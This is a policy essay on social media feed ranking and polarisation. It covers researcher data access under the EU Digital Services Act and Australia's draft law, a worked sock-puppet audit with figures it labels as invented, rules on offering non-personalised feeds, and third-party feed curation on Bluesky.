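Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, a quicker route to data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Even this access has led to disputes. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data about the German election. X objected, and in May, after the vote, the court lifted the order for lack of urgency. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable public data.

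The Commission has gone furthest against X. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for three breaches, which concerned researchers' access to data, paid verification badges and the archive of advertisements. On researchers' access, the Commission objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join Musk's bid to overturn the fine. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry them out, so the deadline falls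 in mid-January 2027.

Even full compliance with that plan would not let outsiders test X's ranking. Public data shows what a post says, who wrote it and how many people liked it, but not whose feeds it appeared in or how high. If hostile posts collect more views, the ranking may have promoted them, or their authors may have more followers. Finding out which requires internal data that only vetted researchers can request. Szymielewicz's *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, an essay from the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon, describes this kind of access as still in its infancy.

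### Risk assessments and audits

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks every year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find, and lists testing and adapting those systems as one way to do so. A yearly audit under Article 37 then checks whether the company has met its obligations.

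The auditor can demand any relevant data and enter the company's premises, which is more access than most academics get. But the auditor's task is to judge compliance, and it can approve a risk assessment without measuring how the feed affects users. EY and KPMG also reached opposite verdicts on similar explanations, which shows how much the result depends on the benchmark each firm picks.

Outsiders see only what the company publishes, and only after a delay. Platforms completed their first risk assessments in the late summer of 2023 and published them around November 2024. Szymielewicz reports that civil society groups found that the assessments recycled much of their material, made many unsupported claims about the measures taken, and focused on content moderation at the expense of design. A company can describe at length how it removes illegal posts without testing whether its ranking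 promotes hostile ones.

Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024 is the main test of these duties. A little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, took the lead with the help of a large TikTok campaign that Romanian intelligence services attributed partly to foreign interference. The Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had managed the risks of coordinated manipulation, particularly of its recommender system. Szymielewicz notes that the public does not know whether TikTok changed that system afterwards, or how. Meta's emergency measures left the same uncertainty about changes to the ranking in the 2020 Facebook trial.

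A legislator could make risk assessments useful evidence by requiring each one to include the randomised comparison of feeds proposed for the disclosure clause. The company would still write the assessment, but it would have to give the auditor and vetted researchers access to the raw data so they could check its figures.

### Data from volunteers

European data protection law lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data, which it must normally provide within a month. They can then pass that copy to researchers, a practice called data donation. TikTok's file, for example, lists videos the user has watched and when. Donated files cover real people over long periods, on phones as well as computers, and researchers can use them without an agreement with the platform.

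Donated histories can't show what users would have seen under another ranking, though. A history might show that a tenth of the videos someone watched attacked a political party, but not whether a chronological feed would have contained fewer. Volunteers may also be unusually interested in politics or privacy, and some will delete embarrassing entries before donating.

Browser extensions like the one Milli and colleagues used on Twitter fill part of that gap because they can capture both feeds at the same moment. But an extension breaks when the platform redesigns its page, and it works only while the company tolerates it. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected the political ads that volunteers saw. That summer AlgorithmWatch ended a project monitoring Instagram through volunteers' browsers after what it described as a threat from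 Facebook. Facebook cited its terms and users' privacy in both cases.

### Artificial accounts and the law

A sock-puppet audit replaces volunteers with scripted fake accounts, so the tester can make two accounts differ only in the politicians they follow. Any difference in their feeds then comes from that choice or from chance. The method exposes nobody's reading habits, but most large platforms forbid fake accounts or automated use, so the tester usually has to break their rules.

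American law partly protects such tests. In a case brought by academics who wanted to use invented profiles to check job sites for discrimination, a federal court in Washington held in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the main federal hacking law. The decision doesn't stop a company from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract.

The Australian Government's September exposure draft addresses the contract problem. It would allow an approved researcher to assume a sock-puppet identity for online safety research despite any other law or any "agreement, contract, deed, policy or other document". The draft defines this as "a false or fictitious identity" that someone assumes in using an online service. Researchers acting in good faith would be immune from civil claims. They could create accounts, record what they see and test how the service responds.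 The eSafety Commissioner could do the same, and could also generate lawful material to test the service, including with AI.

The draft protects the researcher but doesn't require the platform to keep the account open. Its wording on interaction could also hinder ranking audits. It permits "engaging with a user" only as far as necessary to prevent the account's closure, but audit accounts normally need to follow people and like posts, because the ranking system learns from those signals. A researcher could argue that this is engaging with the service, which the draft allows without the same limit, while a platform could argue that liking someone's post is engaging with that person. One sentence permitting follows, likes and similar signals would remove the ambiguity.

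The draft also lets the government make rules for data access schemes that require online services to give data to approved researchers. The rules can specify the kinds of data and research, security requirements and fees, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of providing access. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, puts the maximum penalty for breaching a scheme at a tenth of the maximum for breaching the digital duty of care. But under the draft the rules "may" create a scheme, so researchers get no data until a minister makes the rules.

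To qualify as an approved researcher, a person must work for an Australian university and have the Commissioner's approval. The project must have approval from a university ethics committee and be of a kind that the rules declare to be in the public interest. Journalists, charities and foreign academics don't qualify, even to run sock puppet accounts.

The research must also relate to a matter the Act deals with. If the Act does not cover risks to democracy, as UTS expects, this condition could exclude research on polarisation. A study of whether the compulsory feed controls work would meet it more easily, because the Act includes those controls. An audit comparing the default feed with the user's alternative could qualify as such a study and also measure hostile political posts.

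The House of Representatives amended the bill after September, but the research provisions remained. A Senate committee report from November 2026 lists data access schemes and sock-puppet identities among the bill's main provisions. According to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), the best-known late change before Parliament passed the law was a right for users to sue, which the government added to win the Greens' votes. The conditions described here come from the September draft, so a researcher planning an audit should check them against the Act as passed. Under the draft's timetable, the research provisions would start a year after royal assent, so no approved researcher could use them before late 2027.

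The United States has only a proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in 2022 and again in 2023. It would have the National Science Foundation review researchers' requests for platform data and the Federal Trade Commission set privacy and security safeguards. The 2023 version would also protect researchers from legal liability when they collect public data automatically under those safeguards, and require platforms to publish information about their ranking. That version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress has not enacted any version.

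### One audit, worked through

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a network's ranked feed contains more partisan posts than its chronological one. The figures below are invented, but the method would work on any network that offers both feeds.

1. The tester creates two accounts on identical phones in the same city. Both follow the same 20 accounts about sport, cooking and music. The left-wing persona also follows 20 left-wing politicians and commentators, and the right-wing persona 20 right-wing ones with similar follower counts.
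2. For two weeks each account opens the app twice a day. It pauses for 30 seconds on every political post from its own side, likes one in five of them and scrolls past everything else.
3. Over the next ten days each account opens the app twice a day and only scrolls. In each of the 20 sessions, the tester logs the first 20 posts in the ranked feed and the newest 20 in the chronological feed. That gives 400 posts from each feed for each persona.
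4. Two people label each post as partisan if it argues for or against a party or politician. They don't know which feed it came from.

The tester then subtracts the chronological share from the ranked share and puts a 95% interval around the result:

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the partisan shares in the two feeds, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts, both 400.

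| Persona | Ranked feed | Chronological feed | Difference (points) | Simple interval | Interval allowing for sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 140 of 400 (35%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 10 | 4 to 16 | −1 to 21 |
| Right-wing | 168 of 400 (42%) | 104 of 400 (26%) | 16 | 10 to 22 | 5 to 27 |

The simple interval is too narrow because it treats the 400 posts as independent draws, when posts in the same session can resemble each other. On the evening of a televised debate, for example, half the posts in a session may be about the debate. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of posts in a session and ρ measures how strongly they resemble each other. With 20 posts and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large and the interval about 1.7 times as wide. The left-wing result could then be due to chance, but the right-wing interval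 still excludes zero.

Adding sessions narrows the interval more than making each session longer. If the tester logged five posts in each of 80 sessions, for the same total of 400 posts, the interval for the left-wing persona would be about 3 to 17 points.

This table doesn't show that the network pushes politics harder at conservatives. The gap between the two differences is 6 points, and even the simple interval around it runs from −3 to 15. The tester also had only one account per persona, and two accounts with the same script can receive different feeds because the system tries out different posts on each. Running ten copies of each persona would show how much of the gap is noise.

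The baseline, the chronological feed, depends entirely on the 40 accounts the tester chose, so following fewer politicians would lower its partisan share. The ranked feed also includes posts by strangers. Reporting those posts separately shows whether the increase in partisan share comes from reordering posts by followed accounts or from adding posts by strangers. That distinction matters to a legislator choosing between a rule on ranking and a rule on recommendations from strangers.

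#### What the audit cannot show about real users

The audit measures how the system treats two invented users. Real users behave in more varied ways, and few of them pause for exactly 30 seconds on every post from their own party. The table does not show how many real users resemble either persona, so the 16-point difference is not an estimate of the average user's experience. The system may also treat an account with a two-week history differently from one with six years of likes, and a platform that recognises the script may show it an unusual feed.

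The audit also cannot test whether partisan posts make people dislike the other side, because artificial accounts have no opinions to change. Partisan posts aren't always hostile, so a regulator concerned with affective polarisation should have the labellers mark hostility separately.

### Privacy, security and the platform's veto

Privacy is the strongest objection to opening platform data. A list of everything a person watched can reveal their politics, religion and health. An academic's personality quiz collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it, and the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. This is a good reason to refuse researchers a downloadable copy, but a weaker reason to refuse all access, because researchers can answer most questions about ranking without names, and they can analyse the records on a secure system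 and take away only totals.

Security is a narrower concern, because researchers can study what the feed showed people without the spam thresholds or the trained model. The EU's approach handles this reasonably well, since the platform must say what would be dangerous to release and offer a substitute. The substitute could still be poor, so the regulator needs engineers who can tell whether it is adequate.

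Even with secure access, outsiders still depend on the company to supply accurate data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings were unclear. The error came to light because a researcher noticed that the figures didn't match another report the company had published. The mistake may have been innocent, but studies of political content had relied on the data.

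A law should protect independent data collection even where researchers already have a right to internal data, because it gives them a second source to check the platform's data against. Browser extensions and sock puppet accounts give small, imperfect samples, but the platform doesn't choose what goes into them. A regulator could ask a thousand consenting volunteers to run an extension for a month, then request the platform's own records for the same people and dates. If posts that appeared on the volunteers' screens are missing from the records, the regulator has grounds to question the rest of the data. This check works only if the platform doesn't know in advance who the volunteers are.

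## Offering a feed without personalised recommendations

A feed-choice rule requires a network to let people replace its engagement-based ranking with a feed that does not use profiling. The European Union has required very large online platforms to offer such a feed since 2023. In November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed a law that lets the government require one too. How much these rules achieve depends on details of their wording, such as whether they specify which feed the app opens on, since most people stay with that feed, and whether they require the app to remember a user's choice. Experiments in which people used a chronological feed for weeks or months found no fall in polarisation.

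### An available option, a forced choice or a new default

Supporters of feed choice argue mainly from autonomy, meaning people's ability to make decisions based on their own considered goals. An engagement-ranked feed learns from passing behaviour, so someone who slows down to read every quarrel will get more quarrels, even if they would rather see fewer. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues gave mixed evidence on which feed users prefer. Legislators can use the autonomy argument to justify giving people control without proving that ranking polarises anyone, but it gives no reason to expect calmer politics when people use that control.

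The least demanding rule lets platforms keep the personalised feed as the default but requires them to offer an alternative. Users who object to profiling can switch, and everyone else's feed stays the same. But platforms decide how hard the alternative is to find. In *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, the Science Media Centre's collection of expert reactions, Jean Burgess, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, says platforms have often buried these opt-outs several layers deep in their settings.

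Under a forced choice, the app must ask each user which feed to open on. In principle this respects autonomy best, because no one ends up with a feed through inertia. Apple ran something close to a test of the idea in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Apps could previously track anyone who had not found the right setting, but once they had to ask, most people refused. Refusing tracking had no visible effect for users, however, whereas refusing recommendations changes the whole app. The social network also usually writes the question, and "See posts picked for you" will attract more people than "Let us profile you". Agata Stepnik of the University of Sydney adds that an on-off switch doesn't suit people who want a few recommendations among posts from accounts they follow.

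The strongest rule makes the non-personalised feed the default, so companies may profile people for recommendations only after they opt in. Raffaele Ciriello, at the University of Sydney, argues that without this default the law shifts responsibility for systemic harms onto individuals. In Ireland, People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a version for video-sharing platforms. Adults would get profiled recommendations only if they opted in and the platform had also given them alternatives.

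The objection to an opt-in rule is that many people may prefer recommendations but rarely change their settings, so the state would have picked a feed for them that they like less. A new user who follows nobody would also see an empty feed. The Irish bill also treats people whose age the platform does not know as if they were under 18 and bans recommender algorithms for them altogether, so an adult who refused to prove their age could not choose personalised recommendations.

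Some legislatures have removed the choice for children. California's 2024 law allows personalised feeds for under-18s only with a parent's consent, and in September 2026 the state banned them for under-16s. The Australian draft would stop recommender features from operating for under-16s on social media. The argument for these bans is about protecting children and does not apply to adults.

### Europe's Article 38 and the Dutch case against Meta

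Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Fabbri counted ten recommender systems in Instagram's disclosures, and a user who turns off profiling in the main feed may still get profiled recommendations elsewhere in the app. Article 38 does not require the alternative to be the default or chronological, and it does not limit the data a company collects.

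Two other articles govern how the platform presents the choice. Under Article 27(3), a platform that offers several ranking options must let users select and change their preferred option at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from where the posts appear. Article 25 forbids dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

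In 2025 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over these rules. Meta already offered feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, so the dispute was about how easily users could find them and whether the apps kept their choice. On Instagram, users had to tap the logo at the top of the screen to reach the alternative, and the app went back to the profiled feed the next time they opened it.

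On 2 October 2025, in urgent proceedings, a judge at the Amsterdam District Court largely agreed with Bits of Freedom. The judge held that a choice of feed that does not last defeats the Act's aim of giving users real autonomy, and that Meta's design was a prohibited dark pattern. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice easy to reach and to preserve it when users switched sections or restarted the app. The penalty for delay was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. A Dutch parliamentary election due on 29 October added to the urgency. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the European Commission and EU regulators, rather than national courts, should handle such questions.

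The order covered only users in the Netherlands, and a ruling in urgent proceedings does not settle the matter for a later full trial. But the case shows anyone drafting a rule that a platform can offer the required feed and still defeat its purpose. If the choice of feed resets each time a user opens Instagram, someone who opens it ten times a day has to choose 3,650 times a year instead of once. EY, which audited Instagram under the Act, had missed or accepted this problem.

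In February 2026 Szymielewicz wrote that most very large platforms had introduced an alternative feed under Article 38 but had made it "hardly accessible or non-sticky", and called on the Commission to enforce Article 27(3).

Even if the law requires a user's choice to last, an app could still ask every morning whether they would like to change it. The Act lets the Commission issue guidance on such repeated requests. A legislator could settle this in the statute by allowing one reminder a year and requiring that it go to all users, including those who kept the personalised feed. That would also address the companies' reasonable point that people forget settings they chose long ago. The rule should also require both feeds to have the same functions, so that nobody loses easy access to messages by leaving the personalised feed.

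### Chronological or merely non-profiled

Article 38 excludes only profiling, so platforms can comply with very different feeds. According to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*, TikTok announced in 2023 that its European feeds without personalisation would show popular videos from the user's area and around the world. TikTok described its chronological Following and Friends feeds separately. A TikTok user who turns off profiling can therefore still get a stream of popular videos by strangers.

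A feed of popular posts may be enough for someone who objects to being profiled. It is the weaker option for a legislator worried about polarisation, because it can still reward whatever provokes the most reactions. It does help new users who follow nobody, and it shows people material from outside their circle.

A chronological feed of followed accounts has a different bias, towards accounts that post often. Suppose someone follows 48 friends who each post once a day and two news outlets that each post 60 times a day. The two outlets supply 120 of the 168 posts in a day's feed, or 71%. This helps explain why news organisations supplied a much larger share of the chronological posts than of the ranked ones in the X experiment. If many people used chronological feeds, publishers would have a reason to post more often. A limit on posts per account would reduce the problem but would make the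 feed less simple.

A strong argument for a chronological feed is that anyone can check it by looking at the times on the posts, whereas checking a ranked feed takes code, data or an audit. A sensible rule would require a chronological feed of followed accounts and let the platform add a separate tab of popular posts. The Australian campaign for opt-in feeds asked for much the same arrangement, with followed accounts as the default and any discovery feed based on broad popularity rather than past behaviour.

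### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

The Fix Our Feeds campaign began in December 2025 with an open letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese from Teach Us Consent, a group founded by the activist Chanel Contos. The group wanted recommendation algorithms to be opt-in, mainly because of misogynistic material in young men's feeds. More than 15,000 Australians pledged support, according to Channel 4 News (*Should social media algorithms be opt-in?*, 2026). In April 2026 the Greens introduced a bill that would have made algorithmic feeds opt-in (*Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails*, 2026).

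The Australian government published a draft law on 8 September 2026 and gave the public two weeks to comment. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), a media release from the same day, describes the plan for feeds. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users could opt in to personalised recommendations, or opt out and see posts from the friends and creators they follow. The choice would apply to people over 16. NPR's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promising "genuine and enduring choice".

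The Australian Government's draft law let the Minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", which it defined as tools that let a user manage how a service's design features work, for example by controlling the kind of content the service recommends. It did not mention a notification, a default feed or followed accounts. Parliament was therefore voting on a power to make rules, and the details of the feed choice depended on how a minister would use it.

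Rintoul, in *Social media laws*, reported that the draft fell short of the opt-in default that the Greens and safety advocates wanted. Sarah Henderson, who speaks for the opposition Coalition on communications, said the statute itself should list the harmful design features. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* complained that the draft left too much power with the Communications Minister. That minister, Anika Wells, replied that the Senate could disallow any rule she made. The Senate could block a bad rule this way, but it could not make a minister write a better one.

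The United States government objected on behalf of its companies, warning in a September submission against "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). Albanese told Parliament in October that the law would let Australians decide what they see instead of leaving it to someone in the United States. His answer better fits a rule that offers users a choice than one that sets a chronological default.

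Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026 after the government made a deal with the Greens. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that platforms will have to let users turn off algorithms. According to GeekRadar, Wells announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care, and the vote itself did not add a new button to any app. The communications department is consulting on rules that will determine which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work.

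| Matter for the rules | What the government has announced | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Social media platforms | Which ones |
| Notification | New and existing users will get one | Who approves its wording, timing and design |
| Users who ignore it | Nothing in the September release | Which feed they get |
| Content of the alternative | Friends and creators the user follows | The order of the posts, and whether other parts of the app may still use profiling |
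| Duration | An "enduring" choice that users can change repeatedly | Whether a platform may keep asking people to switch back |

The row about users who ignore the notification is probably the most important. If the personalised feed stays in place when someone swipes the notification away, the plan is an opt-out with one reminder. If the app won't open a feed until the user answers, it is a forced choice. If the user sees posts from accounts they follow until they choose otherwise, it is the opt-in rule that campaigners asked for. Teach Us Consent, which is now running a similar campaign in the UK, regards the law as consistent with its opt-in approach, but the rules could still turn out not to require opt-in.

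The order of the posts is also undecided. Rintoul described the alternative as chronological, but the September release specifies only whose posts the feed would contain. GeekRadar points out that limiting a feed to followed accounts leaves the platform free to order the posts. A network could rank them by the predicted chance of a reply, so a user who opted out of recommendations from strangers would still have a feed ranked by engagement.

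Critics doubted that even a well-written rule would change much. In *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* (Wilkes, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Dali Kaafar called an opt-out "the weakest version of a good idea" because the platform goes on collecting data about people who opt out and profiling them. He is right that this continues. The profiling won't affect the order of a chronological feed, but it keeps the personalised feed up to date, so users may be tempted to switch back. A legislator who wants to stop the profiling itself needs a rule on data collection, which belongs in privacy law.

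In the UTS commentary, Michael Davis of the University of Technology Sydney noted that the draft's duty to prevent harm from design features protects children but not adults, so adults' protection depends on the Minister's tools. He called that mechanism cumbersome and suggested that the general duty to manage risks, with guidelines on good practice, could already have covered it. Compared with a general duty, though, a specific rule lets users and regulators easily see whether an app has complied.

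### How many people would switch

*Duty of choice*, from the Substack newsletter First Principles Policy (2026), quotes the economist Sinclair Davidson, who argued that the reform gives Australians a choice they "already have and mostly don't want", since X and most other platforms have a Following tab. First Principles Policy replied that platforms deliberately make chronological feeds frustrating and regularly reset people to the engagement feed. Both points can be true, and the reply doesn't show that a better chronological feed would be popular.

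The available figures suggest that a substantial minority of users wants a feed without personalised recommendations. In a 2025 survey of 6,217 people in six countries, one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if a platform offered the option, and about a quarter did not know. Lisa Harrison, a communication lecturer at Flinders University, gave these figures to the Science Media Centre. Before the X experiment began, 24% of participants were already using the chronological tab, although the ranked feed was the default.

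The survey gives a rough idea of how much the form of the rule matters. About 20% would switch, 25% are undecided and the remaining 55% would keep recommendations:

- Under an opt-out that people can easily find, at most about 20% would leave, and fewer if inertia holds some of them back.
- Under a forced choice, the undecided would have to pick. If they split evenly, about 32% would leave.
- Under an opt-in rule, the undecided would probably stay on the non-personalised feed, which brings the figure to about 45%. It would be higher still if some people who want recommendations never got round to turning them on.

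These are answers to a hypothetical question, and people might behave quite differently in practice. Harrison says that Europeans who try the alternative feeds drift back to personalised ones, and Burgess expects the same in Australia. The X experiment can't show how quickly that would happen, because the researchers paid participants to stay on their assigned feed.

The notification will influence people's choices as much as their preferences do. Angela Hinz, a psychologist at the University of the Sunshine Coast, expects its framing to have a significant effect on whether people opt in or out. Harrison wants the bill to specify the notification's wording, timing and design, and to give the eSafety Commissioner the power to test them. The Commissioner could test several versions on random groups of users and reject any that moved people strongly towards the company's preferred answer. If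 changing only the wording raises the share who opt out from 20% to 40%, neither figure reliably measures what people want.

### What people see after they switch

The trial by Guess and colleagues during the 2020 US election gives the best evidence on side effects. People who kept the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time a day on the platform than the average American user, while people on the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time there than the ranked group (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%, so the chronological group spent about a ninth less time. Some of that time moved elsewhere, since people with a chronological Instagram feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

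On X, the fall in engagement among people who switched ranking off was too small to separate from chance. Companies have reason to fear an opt-out, but how much they lose may vary widely between networks.

Opting out of Facebook's ranked feed would change what people see in ways that a legislator might not want. The share of political posts was about 15% larger in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources was also larger, although Meta's emergency election measures may have widened that gap. Uncivil posts were less common.

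An earlier internal experiment at Facebook also suggests that people may like their feeds less without ranking. In 2018 the company turned off ranking for about 0.05% of users, who then hid 50% more posts, according to documents that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported on in 2021. Those users also scrolled further and saw more advertisements. The test covered a single version of Facebook and compared a feed that the company had spent years refining with one where it had simply turned ranking off. A company that had to compete for opted-out users might build them a better feed.

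Burgess also predicted that a feed limited to accounts people already follow would narrow the range of views they see. In the Facebook trial, the chronological feed instead showed more content from politically mixed sources. Recommended posts from strangers can add variety, but ranking by predicted engagement doesn't specifically favour strangers who disagree with the user.

### Would an opt-out reduce polarisation?

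In the X experiment, switching ranking on shifted users' views, but switching it off did not undo the shift, probably because people go on following the accounts that ranking introduced to them. An opt-out law might therefore not undo such shifts, since it would mostly switch ranking off for people who have had it for years.

The average effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people who switch multiplied by the average effect on each of them. In the X experiment, switching ranking off moved users an estimated 0.02 standard deviations to the right, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so the largest leftward shift consistent with the data is about 0.02. If one user in five switched, the average leftward shift across all users would be at most 0.004, a thirtieth of the 0.12 shift that switching ranking on caused. Neither this experiment nor the Facebook and Instagram trial found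 a significant change in dislike of the other party.

This calculation leaves out effects that spread between people, such as politicians changing their tone when fewer readers reward anger. It also assumes that the people who opt out are typical users, which is unlikely. Amelie Burgess, a marketing researcher at Adelaide University, told the Science Media Centre that the people most vulnerable to harmful algorithms may be the least likely to notice the problem or change their settings.

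A chronological feed is more promising for new users, because ranking has not yet influenced whom they follow. If they started on it and stayed there, they might avoid the shift that the X experiment measured in people who moved to the ranked feed. Those participants had chosen the chronological feed themselves, though, so new users in general may react differently. The feed would also fail to protect new users if the app used profiling to suggest accounts at sign-up, because it would fill with the same people that ranking would have promoted. A rule for new accounts should therefore cover account suggestions as well as the feed, as Article 38 does by applying to each recommender system.

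Legislators could also require platforms to give existing users a tool that undoes some of ranking's lasting effects. When someone switches feeds, the platform would list the accounts they began following after seeing them in recommendations, and let them unfollow any or all at once. Nobody has tested whether this would change attitudes, and platforms may not have recorded how each follow began. A trial would be inexpensive, and would also test Gauthier and colleagues' explanation for why switching ranking off did not reverse its effects.

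## Letting users choose outside curators

A platform that offers a chronological feed still chooses the alternative to its own ranking. Third-party curation lets users choose an outside service, such as a newspaper, a charity or a hobbyist, to curate their feed instead. Researchers often call such services middleware, because the software sits between the platform and the user. Supporters mainly want to reduce a few companies' power over public debate. There is little evidence on whether middleware would reduce polarisation. Bluesky, the first network to try it on a large scale, has more than 100,000 outside feeds, but most have few subscribers or none.

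### The argument from concentrated power

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama led a Stanford working group that proposed middleware in 2020. The group's argument has four premises:

1. A few platforms can amplify or silence voices on a scale that can change major political outcomes, as Fukuyama wrote in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021).
2. Nobody should hold such power, however well they use it now. Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology* reports the group's comparison with a loaded gun on a table. The people sitting there may never fire it, but someone with worse intentions could pick it up.
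3. The state should not take the power over. Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, recalls the Fairness Doctrine, an old American rule that made broadcasters cover controversial issues in a balanced way. He doubts that a polarised country could agree on what balanced coverage of the "stolen" 2020 election would be.
4. Other remedies leave the power in place. Breaking up Facebook would take years, and people would probably gather on one of its successors because their friends were there. Privacy law may even help the largest companies, which already hold huge stores of data.

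The group concluded that the law should open the platforms to competing curators, so that no single company's ranking reaches everyone.

Events have supported the premise that a platform's power could pass to someone else. In 2021 Fukuyama asked his critics how they would feel if a media tycoon controlled Twitter instead of Jack Dorsey, and Elon Musk bought the company a year later. The premise that platforms can change political outcomes is harder to judge. Experiments on ranking found small effects on individuals, but a small shift can decide a close election. The main gap is in the step from these premises to middleware as the remedy, because middleware reduces a platform's power only to the extent that people use it. If 3% of users pick an outside curator, the platform still ranks posts for the other 97%.

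In *Protocols Not Platforms* (2019), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, argues that any single moderation rule for a huge network will anger many users, however many moderators the company hires, because people disagree about what counts as abuse. He proposes that social networks share a protocol, a public technical standard that any company can build on. Email works this way, so someone who dislikes Gmail can move to another provider and still write to the same people. If leaving a social network were as easy, companies would have to compete on the quality of their filters. Critics of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones could choose a filter that excludes him, his fans could go on reading him, and no company would have to decide for both groups.

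An open standard may not lead to lively competition. Masnick acknowledges that Usenet, an open system of discussion groups, lost out to centralised sites such as Reddit. Changing the shared standard required wide agreement, and running a Usenet server had never been very profitable.

Fukuyama would keep Facebook but open one layer of it to outside curators, which would probably require a law. Masnick would replace the company's private network with a shared one, which a newcomer could try to build without anyone's permission. Dorsey funded Bluesky while he ran Twitter, hoping that Twitter would adopt its protocol, but Bluesky became an independent network.

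### How an outside curator works

An outside curator needs the platform's cooperation at the start and end of the process:

1. The user picks a curator in the app and gives it permission to see the data it needs.
2. The platform exposes posts through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program can request data from another.
3. The curator's software scores the posts, removes some of them or attaches labels.
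4. The curator sends back an ordered list of posts, or the labels.
5. The app fetches the posts on the list, leaves out any that the platform has banned, and displays the rest.

Services differ in how much of the platform's work they take over.

| Form | What the outside service does | What the platform still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Picks posts from the whole network and orders them | Which posts and accounts it bans | Bluesky's custom feeds |
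| Re-ranking | Reorders, adds or removes posts in a batch that the platform has picked | Most of the posts in the batch | The browser extensions in the experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit |
| Filtering | Hides certain posts or accounts | The order of everything else | Block Party, which let Twitter users block or mute accounts in bulk |
| Labelling | Adds a rating or warning | The order of all posts | NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites |

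Fukuyama's group came to believe that only a light version of outside curation, such as labelling, was politically feasible, since platforms already do the costly work of removing pornography and incitement. But labels do not change the order of posts, so platforms would keep the power to amplify them, which the group set out to reduce. Labels may not change what people read much either. In a 2022 trial by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, giving Americans NewsGuard's ratings did not measurably improve the average quality of the news they read.

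Interoperability between networks, which lets a person on one network follow or reply to someone on another, is separate from letting users choose outside curators. Meta's Threads offers it to some extent with Mastodon. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, call this horizontal interoperability, and call access for services built on top of a platform vertical interoperability. Threads still ranks the feed of a user who follows someone on Mastodon. Horizontal interoperability makes it easier to leave a network, but a legislator worried about ranking needs vertical interoperability, which makes it easier to stay without accepting the company's ranking.

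### What happened on Bluesky

Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky and interviewed 24 people who run them and two developers of feed-building tools. Bluesky's public data does not show who opens a feed, so the researchers counted the people who had "liked" it as its subscribers. By this measure, 44% of the feeds had no subscribers. Among the rest, the median feed had 3 and the largest had 50,757. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

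The feeds had about 1.32 million likes in total. Even if each like came from a different person, only 4% of the 33.2 million accounts the researchers found had liked a feed. But likes understate use. One creator said that a feed had to serve a million people at once during major events, about twenty times the number who had liked the most-liked feed.

Most of the feeds simply collect posts that contain chosen words or hashtags, on subjects such as gardening, board games and fan art, so they are closer to a saved search than to a rival ranking system. Of the 24 creators, 21 relied on ready-made tools, and some of those without technical training did not fully understand the filters they had set up.

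Opening Bluesky's network has shifted some power to others but has not spread it widely. In 2024, a single tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all custom feeds, and Bluesky's own servers held 98.9% of users' data. Bluesky's in-house feed, Discover, could learn from clicks and views that outside developers could not see, although the company has recently begun to share such data. Feed creators complained that the app barely tells new users that custom feeds exist. One said the feeds tab shows the same top feeds as two years ago, nearly all in English.

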